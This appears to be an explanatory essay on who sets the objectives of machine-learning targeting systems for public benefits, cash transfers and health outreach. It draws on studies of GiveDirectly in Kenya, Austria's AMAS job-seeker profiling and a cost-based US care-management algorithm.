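# Who sets the objective when machine learning targets public benefits, cash transfers and health outreach

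## What an objective is in a targeting system and who can set it

Targeting means selecting who receives a limited benefit, service or check. A ministry that can pay 50,000 cash grants in a country with 400,000 poor households has to target. So does a clinic with one nurse for home visits, or a benefits office with time to investigate only a few hundred claims a month. Nearly every country has at least one social assistance programme aimed at the poor, according to the World Bank handbook *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022).

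Officials have long selected recipients by broad category (widows, people over 65), through village committees, or with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from visible traits such as roof material or radio ownership. Machine learning is another way to make the estimate. Software finds patterns in past records that link people's traits to some recorded outcome, then uses those patterns to score each new applicant.

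The objective of a targeting system is what it is meant to achieve, including what it predicts, how much each person's gains count and which errors it avoids. Different people usually set it through several decisions made at different times, and some don't realize that they are helping to decide who deserves help.

### The parts of a targeting system

A targeting system has a budget, data on applicants, a target variable, a model that scores applicants, a rule that allocates places based on the scores, and a measure that somebody later uses to judge success.

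The budget fixes how many people in need will go without before a single application arrives. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, put this into a compact formula. Let each person have recorded traits x and an outcome y, let u(y, a) be the good done by serving (a = 1) or not serving (a = 0) a person with outcome y, and let α be the share of the population that the programme can serve. The best targeting rule π then solves:

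maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

The objective is to assign places based on traits alone, making the average good as large as possible without running out of places. Most technical work takes the data, u and α as given and looks for π, but a planner chose those three beforehand. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that adding places without changing the rule may do far more good than perfecting the rule for a programme that is too small.

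Institutions mostly collect data for reasons other than targeting. Hospitals record costs because insurers pay bills, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, so cost is what a model-builder finds in the files. The choice of what to record can also change what a government means by poverty. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, Peru's household targeting system. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises their argument that such systems speed up paperwork and can also reshape how a state defines a social problem and decides who deserves support.

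The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as household consumption or past health costs. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe three ways in which this choice can disadvantage a group. The group may simply have less of the chosen quantity. The records may measure it worse for them, as arrest records do for crime. Or the available data may predict it less well for them. Mismeasurement is the nastiest of these, because the test data carry the same mistake and the accuracy figures look fine. (Some systems act again and again on the same people, like one in India that picks which mothers get a health worker's call. There a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score, joins the target variable in carrying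 the objective.)

Then the model. Fitting one means choosing a penalty for wrong guesses, and a common choice, squared error, treats overestimating a destitute household's consumption by $10 as exactly as bad as underestimating a comfortable household's by $10. For the people concerned these are very different mistakes:

- An exclusion error leaves out someone the programme exists to help: a widow living on a dollar a day gets no grant because her tin roof raised her score.
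- An inclusion error helps someone the programme does not exist to help: a shopkeeper with a thatched roof gets the grant.

In a system that sets prices, such as Kenya's health premium formula, the same errors are charging a poor household as if it were better off and charging a better-off household as if it were poor. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* notes that a fixed budget makes some exclusion inevitable, and that every place given to a better-off person uses money that could have helped a poor one. Analysts can combine the two kinds of error into a single accuracy score, but they have to choose how to weight them, because the data don't determine the weights. The F1 score weights them equally, while F2 gives exclusion errors twice the weight.

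Once people have been scored, a targeting system needs a rule for choosing who receives the benefit. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category, then moves to the next, until places run out. Members of the category where they run out have equal chances at the remaining places. Weighted shares give each category a fixed share of the places. If there are 100 places, and 80 people are in high need, 100 in medium need and 120 in low need, strict ranking serves all 80 in high need and 20 in medium need. Weighted shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent serve 50, 30 and 20 people respectively. If the budget is halved, weighted shares halve everyone's chances, while strict ranking serves 50 people in high need and nobody in medium need. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking, the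 relative gap between social groups in their chances of a place can grow without limit as places become scarcer, even when there is no discrimination within categories.

The last element is the measure of success, which *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* illustrates with an example. Ten people have incomes from $6 to $100, and four of them, at $6, $8, $11 and $15, fall below a poverty line of $20. The government has $30 and aims it at the poorest two. If it reaches exactly those two, the programme has made no errors against its intended target, but its exclusion error against the poverty line is 50 per cent because two of the four poor people are left out. If the money goes to the third and fourth poorest instead, the error rates against the poverty line stay the same, while the inclusion and exclusion errors against the intended target both rise to 100 per cent.

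Counting money instead of errors still leaves a choice of measure. Fifteen dollars lifts any one of the four people over the poverty line, so the number of poor people falls by two whichever pair gets paid. The poverty gap, the total sum needed to bring everyone up to the line, starts at $40 and falls by $26 if the poorest pair gets the money and by $14 if the other pair does. A minister who reports the headcount has no reason to prefer either pair. The United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) asks its monitors to distinguish design errors, which point to a problem with the criteria or the approach, from implementation errors, where staff misapplied agreed criteria.

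### Four applicants and one grant

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome. If a jobseeker finds work after five months with training and would have needed seven without it, the training shortens the search by two months. Economists write the effect as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with help minus the outcome without. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so every figure for a treatment effect is an estimate.

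A welfare weight is how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. If the poorest families have a weight of 2 and all others have a weight of 1, $10 for one of the poorest families counts as much as $20 for any other. Governments occasionally write these weights down. The Biden administration brought them into Circular A-4, the main US guidance on analysing federal regulations, and the Trump administration rescinded its revisions in 2025, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025). More often the weights stay implicit, and an outsider cannot easily tell them apart from treatment effects. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) starts from this ambiguity. When a policy puts one person ahead of another, it may be because that person benefits more, or because the policy gives their gains more weight.

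Now take four applicants for a single grant, with invented numbers and a poverty line of $60 a month.

| Applicant | Monthly consumption | Expected gain in monthly income from the grant | Past year's cost to public services | Monthly cost of lifting to the poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | **$30** | $6 | $20 | $30 |
| Bashir | $40 | **$18** | $50 | $20 |
| Carla | $48 | $9 | **$400** | $12 |
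| Daniel | $56 | $7 | $90 | **$4** |

If the program ranks people by lowest consumption, Amina gets the grant. If it ranks them by largest expected gain, Bashir gets it. Carla gets it if the ranking is by highest past service cost, and Daniel gets it if the ranking is by the lowest cost of lifting a person out of poverty.

All the figures in the table are correct by construction, so a more accurate model would not settle whom to pick. Someone who thinks the worst off come first will pick Amina. A donor who wants the most change per dollar will pick Bashir, and a government that has promised to cut the number of poor people will be tempted to pick Daniel. Hardly anyone would defend past cost as a goal in itself, but an agency that has billing records and little else will pick Carla if it treats cost as a proxy for need. Amina's past cost of $20 might mean that she is healthy, or that the nearest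 clinic is too far to walk to.

Welfare weights let a planner mix these views. Amina gets the grant only if a dollar of gain to her counts for more than three times as much as a dollar of gain to Bashir (18 divided by 6). Someone has to choose that relative weight, and leaving it out of the calculation counts their gains equally.

### From a stated purpose to a prediction task

The law behind that grant might give its purpose as "to relieve hardship", and all four rankings could be defended as serving it. A programme's stated purpose is several steps removed from the quantity that its software optimises. Grosh and colleagues, who call targeting "a tool, not an objective", describe these steps as a chain from a policy objective such as reducing poverty, through a programme, a targeting method and a delivery system, to the metrics that describe the result.

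Researchers call part of this chain "problem formulation." *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as turning a real-world problem into a prediction task. In its example, a bank wants creditworthy borrowers and ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment.

Passi and Barocas describe how one team set an objective, drawing on six months of fieldwork at a US company. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers asked for better "quality" leads, which the team first took to mean people whom a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which the company held for about a tenth of its leads. Market wisdom put the crucial threshold at 500, and the task became sorting people into those above and below it. Nearly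 everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the first definition, but a person below 500 might never reach one under the second. Passi and Barocas do not think it obvious which is fairer, since matching people to dealers also reproduces whatever biases the dealers already had. They saw no explicit debate about fairness on the team. Missing data and the price of buying more largely determined the choice. The company eventually halted the project because the model did little better than chance near the threshold.

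That was one private firm, but *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found much the same habits in interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They judged a target variable by validity (whether it measures what they care about), predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and ease of moving it to another setting. They compromised more readily on validity than on predictive performance. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another, modelling complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict and switched to kidney problems. That project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been more careful in a clinic. But in a benefits system, the same switch would change who gets help because some kinds of need are easier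 to predict than others.

Liu and colleagues conclude that formalising a problem and building a model for it is already a policy intervention. They grant that it can force an agency to be clear about its goals, and that manual systems were not much clearer. They cite a study of US housing vouchers whose priority categories mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor. But a prediction task can include only some of those goals, so the others are left out.

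### Who controls which part

| Party | What it typically controls |
|---|---|
| Legislature | The stated purpose, legal eligibility and the budget |
| Ministry or agency | Categories and their order, the application form, the cut-off |
| Funder | Conditions on the money, including which results to report |
| Consultant | The questionnaire or scoring scheme that an agency adopts |
| Vendor | The target variable and training data of a product it sells to many agencies |
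| Engineer | The choice among available target variables, the penalty for errors, the point at which a model is good enough |
| Front-line staff | What goes into the record, and how much the score counts in the end |
| Recipients | Whether to apply, what to report, whether to appeal |

In practice, these roles overlap. In 2013 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, acting as both ministry and funder, told cities that received federal housing money to standardise how they assessed homeless people and to put the most vulnerable first. Many cities responded by adopting the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire from the consultancy OrgCode that anyone could download for free. The department had set the priority, but a private firm defined vulnerability for those cities. Caseworkers gathered the answers in hour-long conversations about stigmatised and very personal matters. After evaluations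 found worse outcomes for some groups, OrgCode announced that cities should phase the tool out.

Cities without the staff or data to build their own model are in a weak position to set the objective. Liu and colleagues observe that these cities must use a public tool or buy from a vendor, whose performance figures usually come from a different population. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) reviews research on automated public decisions that found discretion moving from regulators to developers, some of them outside contractors. Public officials often take part when the agency buys a system and when it goes live, but they may be absent in between, when someone picks the target variable.

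Front-line staff can largely override the objective that designers build into a targeting system. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended, for each jobseeker, the employment programme with the best estimated treatment effect. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations and continued to assign jobseekers to programmes using their own judgement.

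Recipients have the least control. In the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, people can respond to, appeal or contest decisions about them only after others have chosen the target variable, the weights and the cut-off.

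## Deciding whom to help: the worst off or those who gain most

A planner with more applicants than places can start with the people who have least, start with those who would gain most, or try to bring everyone above a poverty line for as little money as possible. Often the planner would choose the same people under any of these aims. The choices differ when whatever keeps people poor, such as old age or the lack of a nearby market, also limits what they can do with the help. Hospitals face a similar choice when they have one intensive-care bed and the sickest patient isn't the most likely to recover.

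### Putting a number on aversion to inequality

Economists weigh need against gain with a social welfare function, which turns each household's consumption into a score and adds up the scores. A common version is:

u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log c when ρ = 1

Here c is a household's consumption and ρ is the planner's aversion to inequality. A small gain is valued at 1/c^ρ per dollar, so at ρ = 0 a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. If one household consumes half as much as another, a dollar to the poorer one counts twice as much at ρ = 1 and four times as much at ρ = 2. When ρ is very high, only the poorest household matters.

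A planner has one grant and must choose between two households. Household A consumes 1.0 and would gain 0.2 from the grant, while household B consumes 2.0 and would gain 0.8. The planner scores each household with and without the grant, then chooses the one whose score would rise more.

| ρ | Rise in A's score | Rise in B's score | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | **0.80** | B |
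| 1 | 0.18 | **0.34** | B |
| 2 | **0.17** | 0.14 | A |

At ρ = 2, A's score rises from −1 to −1/1.2, and B's rises from −1/2 to −1/2.8. The larger gain switches from B to A at a ρ of about 1.8.

Data can't determine ρ, because how much A's gain should count is a judgement. A survey can measure what A and B consume, and an experiment can estimate what households like them would gain, but neither can settle how to weigh those gains. Some economists base ρ on people's attitudes to risk, arguing that someone who didn't know whether they would be A or B would want a policy that matched their own willingness to take risks. Somebody still has to judge that people's attitudes to their own risks are the right basis for deciding whether a public policy is fair. Analysts can also infer the weights a programme has been using from its past choices, but those weights may be wrong.

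### Cash transfers in Kenya

The closest look at this trade-off for cash comes from Siaya County in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households money without conditions, enrolled every family living under a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Each got about $1,000 by mobile phone in three payments, roughly three-quarters of a year's household spending. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, compared 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without the programme, surveying them between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start of payments. (Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and was on its board at the time.)

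From 16 traits of the kind used in proxy means tests, such as household size and ownership of major assets, they predicted how much each household would consume without a transfer and how much a transfer would raise that consumption. They predicted the gains with a causal forest, which averages over many decision trees. A decision tree splits households by one trait at a time, for example into those with more than four members and the rest. In a causal forest, the software chooses splits where the difference in consumption between households with and without transfers is large on one side and small on the other. Because the villages that got the money were chosen at random, those differences reflect the transfer rather than earlier differences between villages.

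The team grew the forests on four-fifths of the households and used them to classify the remaining fifth, rotating until they had classified every household. They repeated this process 150 times with different splits. They labelled half of the households "most deprived" and half "most impacted", and a household could carry both labels or neither. Selecting the households with the highest predicted gains will also select some whose predictions are high by luck, a problem known as the winner's curse. The team therefore used the predictions only to form the groups, and measured the gains by comparing households with and without transfers inside each group.

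In the most deprived half, consumption per person without a transfer was 31 per cent below average. In the most impacted half it was 25 per cent above average, but the transfer raised household consumption by 64 per cent more than it did in the most deprived half. Assets and income showed the same pattern, with smaller differences in the gains. Household size largely determined which households fell into each half. Larger households gained more from the money and were also better off per head without it, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a new line of business. Choosing impact over deprivation here means moving money from small households with elderly heads to larger ones with more working-age adults.

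Haushofer and colleagues then worked out whom a planner would choose at different levels of aversion to inequality. Their main formula differs from the one above, which cannot handle a few negative predictions, but they report similar results with both. They explain aversion through a gamble that is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a sure $50 instead, and laboratory experiments in Nairobi imply a figure only slightly lower. A planner who had to choose one half or the other would pick the most deprived half only if they were as averse as someone who would accept $36 to $38. Even at $33, the strongest aversion tested, a planner free to pick any households would give between 41 and 64 per cent of the transfers to households outside the most deprived half, depending on the outcome.

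In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting on deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". "Extremely" is relative to how cautious people are when taking risks themselves, and a planner who thinks the public owes the destitute more than that caution suggests could accept the description.

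The answer also depends on what counts as a gain. On an index of food hardships, such as how often family members skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the most impacted half. On the household's total food consumption, the most impacted half gained about twice as much. Haushofer and colleagues prefer the total, because every household received the same sum and a per-person measure makes gains in large families look small. A charity that aims to prevent skipped meals might reasonably prefer the index. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no sign of a trade-off. Everyone in the Kenyan comparison lived under thatch and tended to be poorer than the neighbours with metal roofs, so the results do not support sending the money to the well-off.

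### Need as a claim, and gains that nobody can observe

A planner with a high ρ gives extra weight to poor people's gains, but someone who would gain little from a grant still ranks low, however poor she is. Many people think instead that a destitute person has a claim on the community's help because she is destitute, regardless of how productively she would use the money. Few would want a food bank to turn away a frail widow because the young couple behind her would benefit more from the food.

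The Kenyan results give this objection some support, since households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the cash. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting the largest effects may deepen existing inequalities, because groups that face discrimination may benefit less from the same grant. They suggest a portfolio, with cash for those who gain most from it and other, larger or longer-lasting help for those who gain least. That is a good answer if somebody pays for the other help, but excluding widows from the cash programme does not ensure that anyone will.

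Still, need can't be the only criterion. A rule that ignored gains would offer business training to the poorest applicant even if that person couldn't run a business, which would waste a place. The case for prioritizing need seems strongest for cash and food, which nearly anyone can use, and weakest for services that work only for some people.

Gains are also much harder to measure than need. An agency can check its predictions of need by surveying a sample of households and comparing their consumption with what its model predicted. But it can never check the predicted gain for a single household, and it can check average gains properly only if a comparable group has gone without the benefit. The errors can be large even with a good experiment. Haushofer and colleagues reran their analysis with ordinary linear regression, long the standard tool for building proxy means tests. The group selected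 by regression had a predicted gain in consumption 151 per cent higher than the group selected by the causal forest, but its actual gain was 20 per cent lower. A ministry relying on the regression would have believed that it could reach very poor people and also get very large gains.

Decisions based on expected gain are also harder to explain to applicants. An applicant wrongly recorded as having a metal roof can show that it is thatch, but she has no obvious way to dispute an estimate that the money would help her neighbor more.

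### Austria's plan to favour the middle

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, based a strategy on expected gains but did not estimate them. From 2016 it developed AMAS, a system for scoring job-seekers, whose name comes from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The research firm Synthesis Forschung designed the model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes how it worked.

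The firm and the AMS agreed on two definitions of success. The short-term definition was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term one was at least 180 days within 24 months. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up points for a person's traits and converts the total into a probability. It used sex, age group, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history and the state of the local labour market. Two cut-offs, chosen by considering how often the predictions proved right, then sorted job-seekers into three groups.

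| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | Above 66% on the short-term definition | Mostly left to find work themselves |
| Middle chances | Everyone else | Most of the expensive training and job subsidies |
| Low chances | Below 25% on the long-term definition | Cheaper counselling from outside providers |

The AMS reasoned that people with a high chance of finding work would soon do so anyway, and that costly measures didn't improve the prospects of people with a low chance enough. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, describe this reasoning as the centre of a deliberate change of strategy, meant to make the AMS's spending more effective. Officials openly chose whom to favour, but the target variable was a person's chance of finding work, while the aim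 was to spend money where it changed that chance most. The AMS therefore had to assume that the middle group gained most.

Critics first noticed that the formula deducts points for being a woman and for having care duties, which the model counted only for women. For a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, no health problems, a steady work record in services and a favourable local labour market, the short-term formula gives a 52 per cent chance. For an otherwise identical woman with care duties, it gives 45 per cent. Being 50 or over lowers the score far more than either of these factors. Whether a lower score hurts depends on where a person starts, because the training goes to the middle group. A lower score can move one woman into that group from the high group and another out of it into the low group.

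The AMS had started using the classification by November 2018, and researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (2019) soon questioned whether it was fair. Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues (2020) criticized the objective itself in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria: How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*. They cite research on employment agencies in Austria, Germany and Switzerland which found that the agencies' most important measure of performance was how fast people returned to work.

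The government defended AMAS as an aid to advisers. The labour ministry's leaflet, BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), presented it as a way to improve support and promised an outside evaluation. In training slides, the AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and left the decision to the adviser, except where an AMS rule fixed the group, as it did for young people, or where a further check disagreed with the adviser. But the data protection authority argued that advisers with shortened appointments might routinely adopt the score, according to a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The judgment also records that the model took no account of motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

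Eppel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research were the first to test the assumption about the middle group, in a study for Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation. They took people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, worked out which group AMAS would have put them in, and compared those who had received each kind of support with similar people who hadn't, over up to five years. Subsidies to employers and jobs in non-profit projects clearly worked better for the low group than for the middle. Training courses raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low group, relative to what people would have achieved anyway. Help with course fees raised employment by about the same number of percentage points in both groups.

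They suspect that the AMS had been looking at the wrong figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 people in the middle group have jobs after a course and 50 would have had them anyway, while in the low group the figures are 30 and 15. The success rate is twice as high in the middle group, but the course produced 15 extra jobs in the low group and only 10 in the middle. The study matched similar people, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because caseworkers may have picked participants for reasons that the records don't show. The organisations that paid for the study also represent workers. But the AMS had no comparable test to support its plan, which would have moved expensive help away from some of the people who benefited most from it.

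The courts took five years to settle a different dispute, about data protection. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, when advisers were due to be required to use it, unless the AMS found a proper legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. The Supreme Administrative Court threw out that ruling in December 2023 and sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the lower court again found for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court ruled this way because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score, so this was not the kind of automated decision that European data protection law forbids.

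The AMS had already deleted the data and the model in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Kopf maintained that the tool would have made support faster and more successful. None of the judgments depended on whether the middle group should have come first.

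### Ending extreme poverty at the lowest cost

A planner can avoid estimating gains by treating a dollar transferred as a dollar of extra consumption and trying to get everyone over a poverty line. Suppose $20 a month is available for the four applicants of the previous section, who live on $30 (Amina), $40 (Bashir), $48 (Carla) and $56 (Daniel), and the poverty line is $60. To minimize the number of poor people, the planner pays Daniel $4 and Carla $12, which brings both up to the line. To minimize the poverty gap, which is the total shortfall, the planner can split the money in any way that leaves nobody above the line. To minimize the sum of the squared shortfalls, which gives deep poverty more weight, the planner gives Amina $15 and Bashir $5, leaving both on $45 and all four people poor.

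Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, work out what such aims would cost when a government can see only traits like housing materials and must guess at consumption. Let x be a household's traits, y its consumption, t(x) the transfer to households with those traits, B the budget per household and L the loss that the planner wants to keep small:

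minimise E[L(y + t(x))] subject to t(x) ≥ 0 and E[t(x)] ≤ B

If L is the shortfall below the poverty line (the poverty gap), an extra dollar for households with traits x cuts the expected loss by the probability that such a household is still poor after its transfer. The money therefore goes first to the kinds of household most likely to be poor, until every kind that receives money is equally likely to remain poor. If L instead counts the poor, the extra dollar goes to the kind of household with the most members just below the line. Sahoo and colleagues show that this bias towards people just below the line persists when information is imperfect, so they base their main estimates on the poverty gap.

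Those estimates use household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's extremely poor people. People count as extremely poor if they live on less than $2.15 a day at 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Cutting the extreme poverty rate in these countries from 12 per cent to 1 per cent would cost $170 billion a year, which is 19 per cent of the cost of paying everyone a basic income equal to the poverty line. It is also 5.5 times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost if governments could see everyone's consumption. Extrapolated to the whole world, the estimated cost is $318 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of global GDP.

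A simpler rule, under which each household gets either nothing or one standard amount, raises the cost for the 23 countries by 43 per cent, to $243 billion. Favouring poorer households adds little or nothing to the cost. Policies designed to minimise the poverty headcount were no cheaper at reducing it than policies designed to minimise the poverty gap, because the planner has to estimate how many households of each kind are at each level of consumption, which is statistically harder than what minimising the gap requires. An official who prefers the headcount because it is easy to announce can therefore target the gap and still report a lower headcount.

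The estimates assume new money, so a government that paid for the transfers by cutting existing programmes would achieve less than estimated. They also leave out administrative costs, which Sahoo and colleagues expect to be far smaller than the transfers, and effects on prices and exchange rates, which transfers this large could well have.

Prediction error makes these aims harder to meet too. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, studies a planner who tries to minimize squared distances from the poverty line and treats predicted incomes as if they were exact. He proves that some other rule always does at least as well and sometimes better. The largest predicted shortfalls are partly due to prediction error, so the planner overpays those households and misses others. In simulations with survey data from nine African countries, a rule that gives less weight to uncertain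 predictions reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same predictions and budget ceiling.

### When places run short

Most programmes hand out places or standard grants, so once the planner has put people in order, a budget cut leaves particular people without help. Which people depends on whether the programme uses strict ranking, which serves the neediest category first, or weighted shares, which reserve some places for every category.

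The widening gap that Moon and Guha describe arises when social groups are unevenly spread across the categories. In the earlier example of 80 people in high need, 100 in medium need and 120 in low need, with the same shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, suppose that half of the 300 people come from the north of a city and half from the south. The north has 72 of the people in high need, 50 of those in medium need and 28 of those in low need, and the south has the rest.

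| Places | Strict ranking: chance in north / south | Ratio | Weighted shares: chance in north / south | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 75% / 32% | 2.3 | 69% / 38% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 55% / 12% | 4.6 | 43% / 24% | 1.8 |
| 80 | 48% / 5% | **9.0** | 34% / 19% | 1.8 |

Under strict ranking, the north's advantage grows from about two to one to nine to one as the budget halves, even though northerners and southerners in the same category are treated alike. Below 80 places, the ratio stays at nine to one because every place goes to the high-need category, which has nine times as many people in the north as in the south. If only one of the 80 people in that category lived in the south, the ratio would be 79 to one. This is why Moon and Guha find no general upper limit on the ratio.

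The percentage-point gap between northerners' and southerners' chances, by contrast, is 43 points under strict ranking whether there are 160, 100 or 80 places, and falls to 21 points at 40 places. An agency that cut places from 80 to 40 could truthfully report a narrowing gap even though southerners' chances were still a ninth of northerners'.

Strict ranking can still be justified. If the categories measure need correctly, the north has more people in high need, and a nine-to-one split follows from putting need first when money is tight. But if the score overstates need in the north, strict ranking nearly excludes the south because of that error, and the error matters more as the budget shrinks. Weighted shares limit the effect of such an error, but they leave some people in high need without a place while giving places to people in low need.

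The rules also differ in who loses out when more people apply. If 20 more people in high need apply for the 100 places, strict ranking serves everyone in high need and leaves no places for the medium category. Under weighted shares, people in high need still have only 50 places, so their chances of getting one fall from 63 to 50 per cent, while everyone else's chances stay the same.

When places run out partway through a category, someone has to choose among people whom the programme treats as equally deserving. Moon and Guha assume that these people have equal chances, which amounts to a lottery. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to research on notions of welfare that would justify randomness more widely. The case for it is good when the differences between scores are too small to be reliable. If two households' predicted consumption differs by less than the usual prediction error, their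 claims to help are about equal, yet ranking them would favour the same one every year.

Drawing lots also gives an agency the comparison group it needs to measure gains, as the random choice of villages did in Kenya. If the AMS had drawn lots for some of its training places, it could have found out whether the middle group gained most before planning its spending around that idea.

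## Choosing what to predict: health costs and other proxies for need

Once a planner has decided whom to put first, someone has to choose a measure in the agency's records to represent that aim. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has to infer sickness from diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and bills. Bills are a convenient target variable because they exist for every insured patient, cost nothing extra to collect and already appear in the reports that managers read. Other organisations have also used data they already had. A health charity in India used the time mothers spent listening to recorded advice as a proxy for health, and Dutch cities trained models on past welfare investigations.

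A model can predict such a target very well and still pick the wrong people, and its accuracy figures won't reveal the problem.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This care is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose which patients to offer it to. By industry estimates, such software scored about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s.

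Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one of the most widely used care management algorithms. They had its input data, the quantity it predicted, and its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get to see this information. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures and medicines, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its developers had left race out. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3 per cent of scores for its care management programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

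The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, much as the Austrian employment service assumed that its middle group gained most from training. The manufacturer then used future cost to represent need. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this choice reasonable on its face, since sicker people cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, so a company that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

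At the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care later cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per white patient.

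Both findings can be true because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so other barriers must explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor.

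The shortfall in spending on Black patients shows up only in a comparison with equally ill white patients. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2.

### What happened when the target changed

To gauge the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This doesn't show what a better model would do, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and never moved a sicker white patient above the cut-off.

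They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way but each with a different target. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays, which care management is supposed to prevent. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
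|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | **14.8%** | **26.7%** |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. But the selected patients then account for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a finance director who hopes the programme will pay for itself. Predicting avoidable costs may suit that director better than predicting total costs, because care management tends to prevent crises while raising spending on primary care and help at home.

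Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at random within each band of scores, 18.3 per cent would have been Black. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness within each band, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

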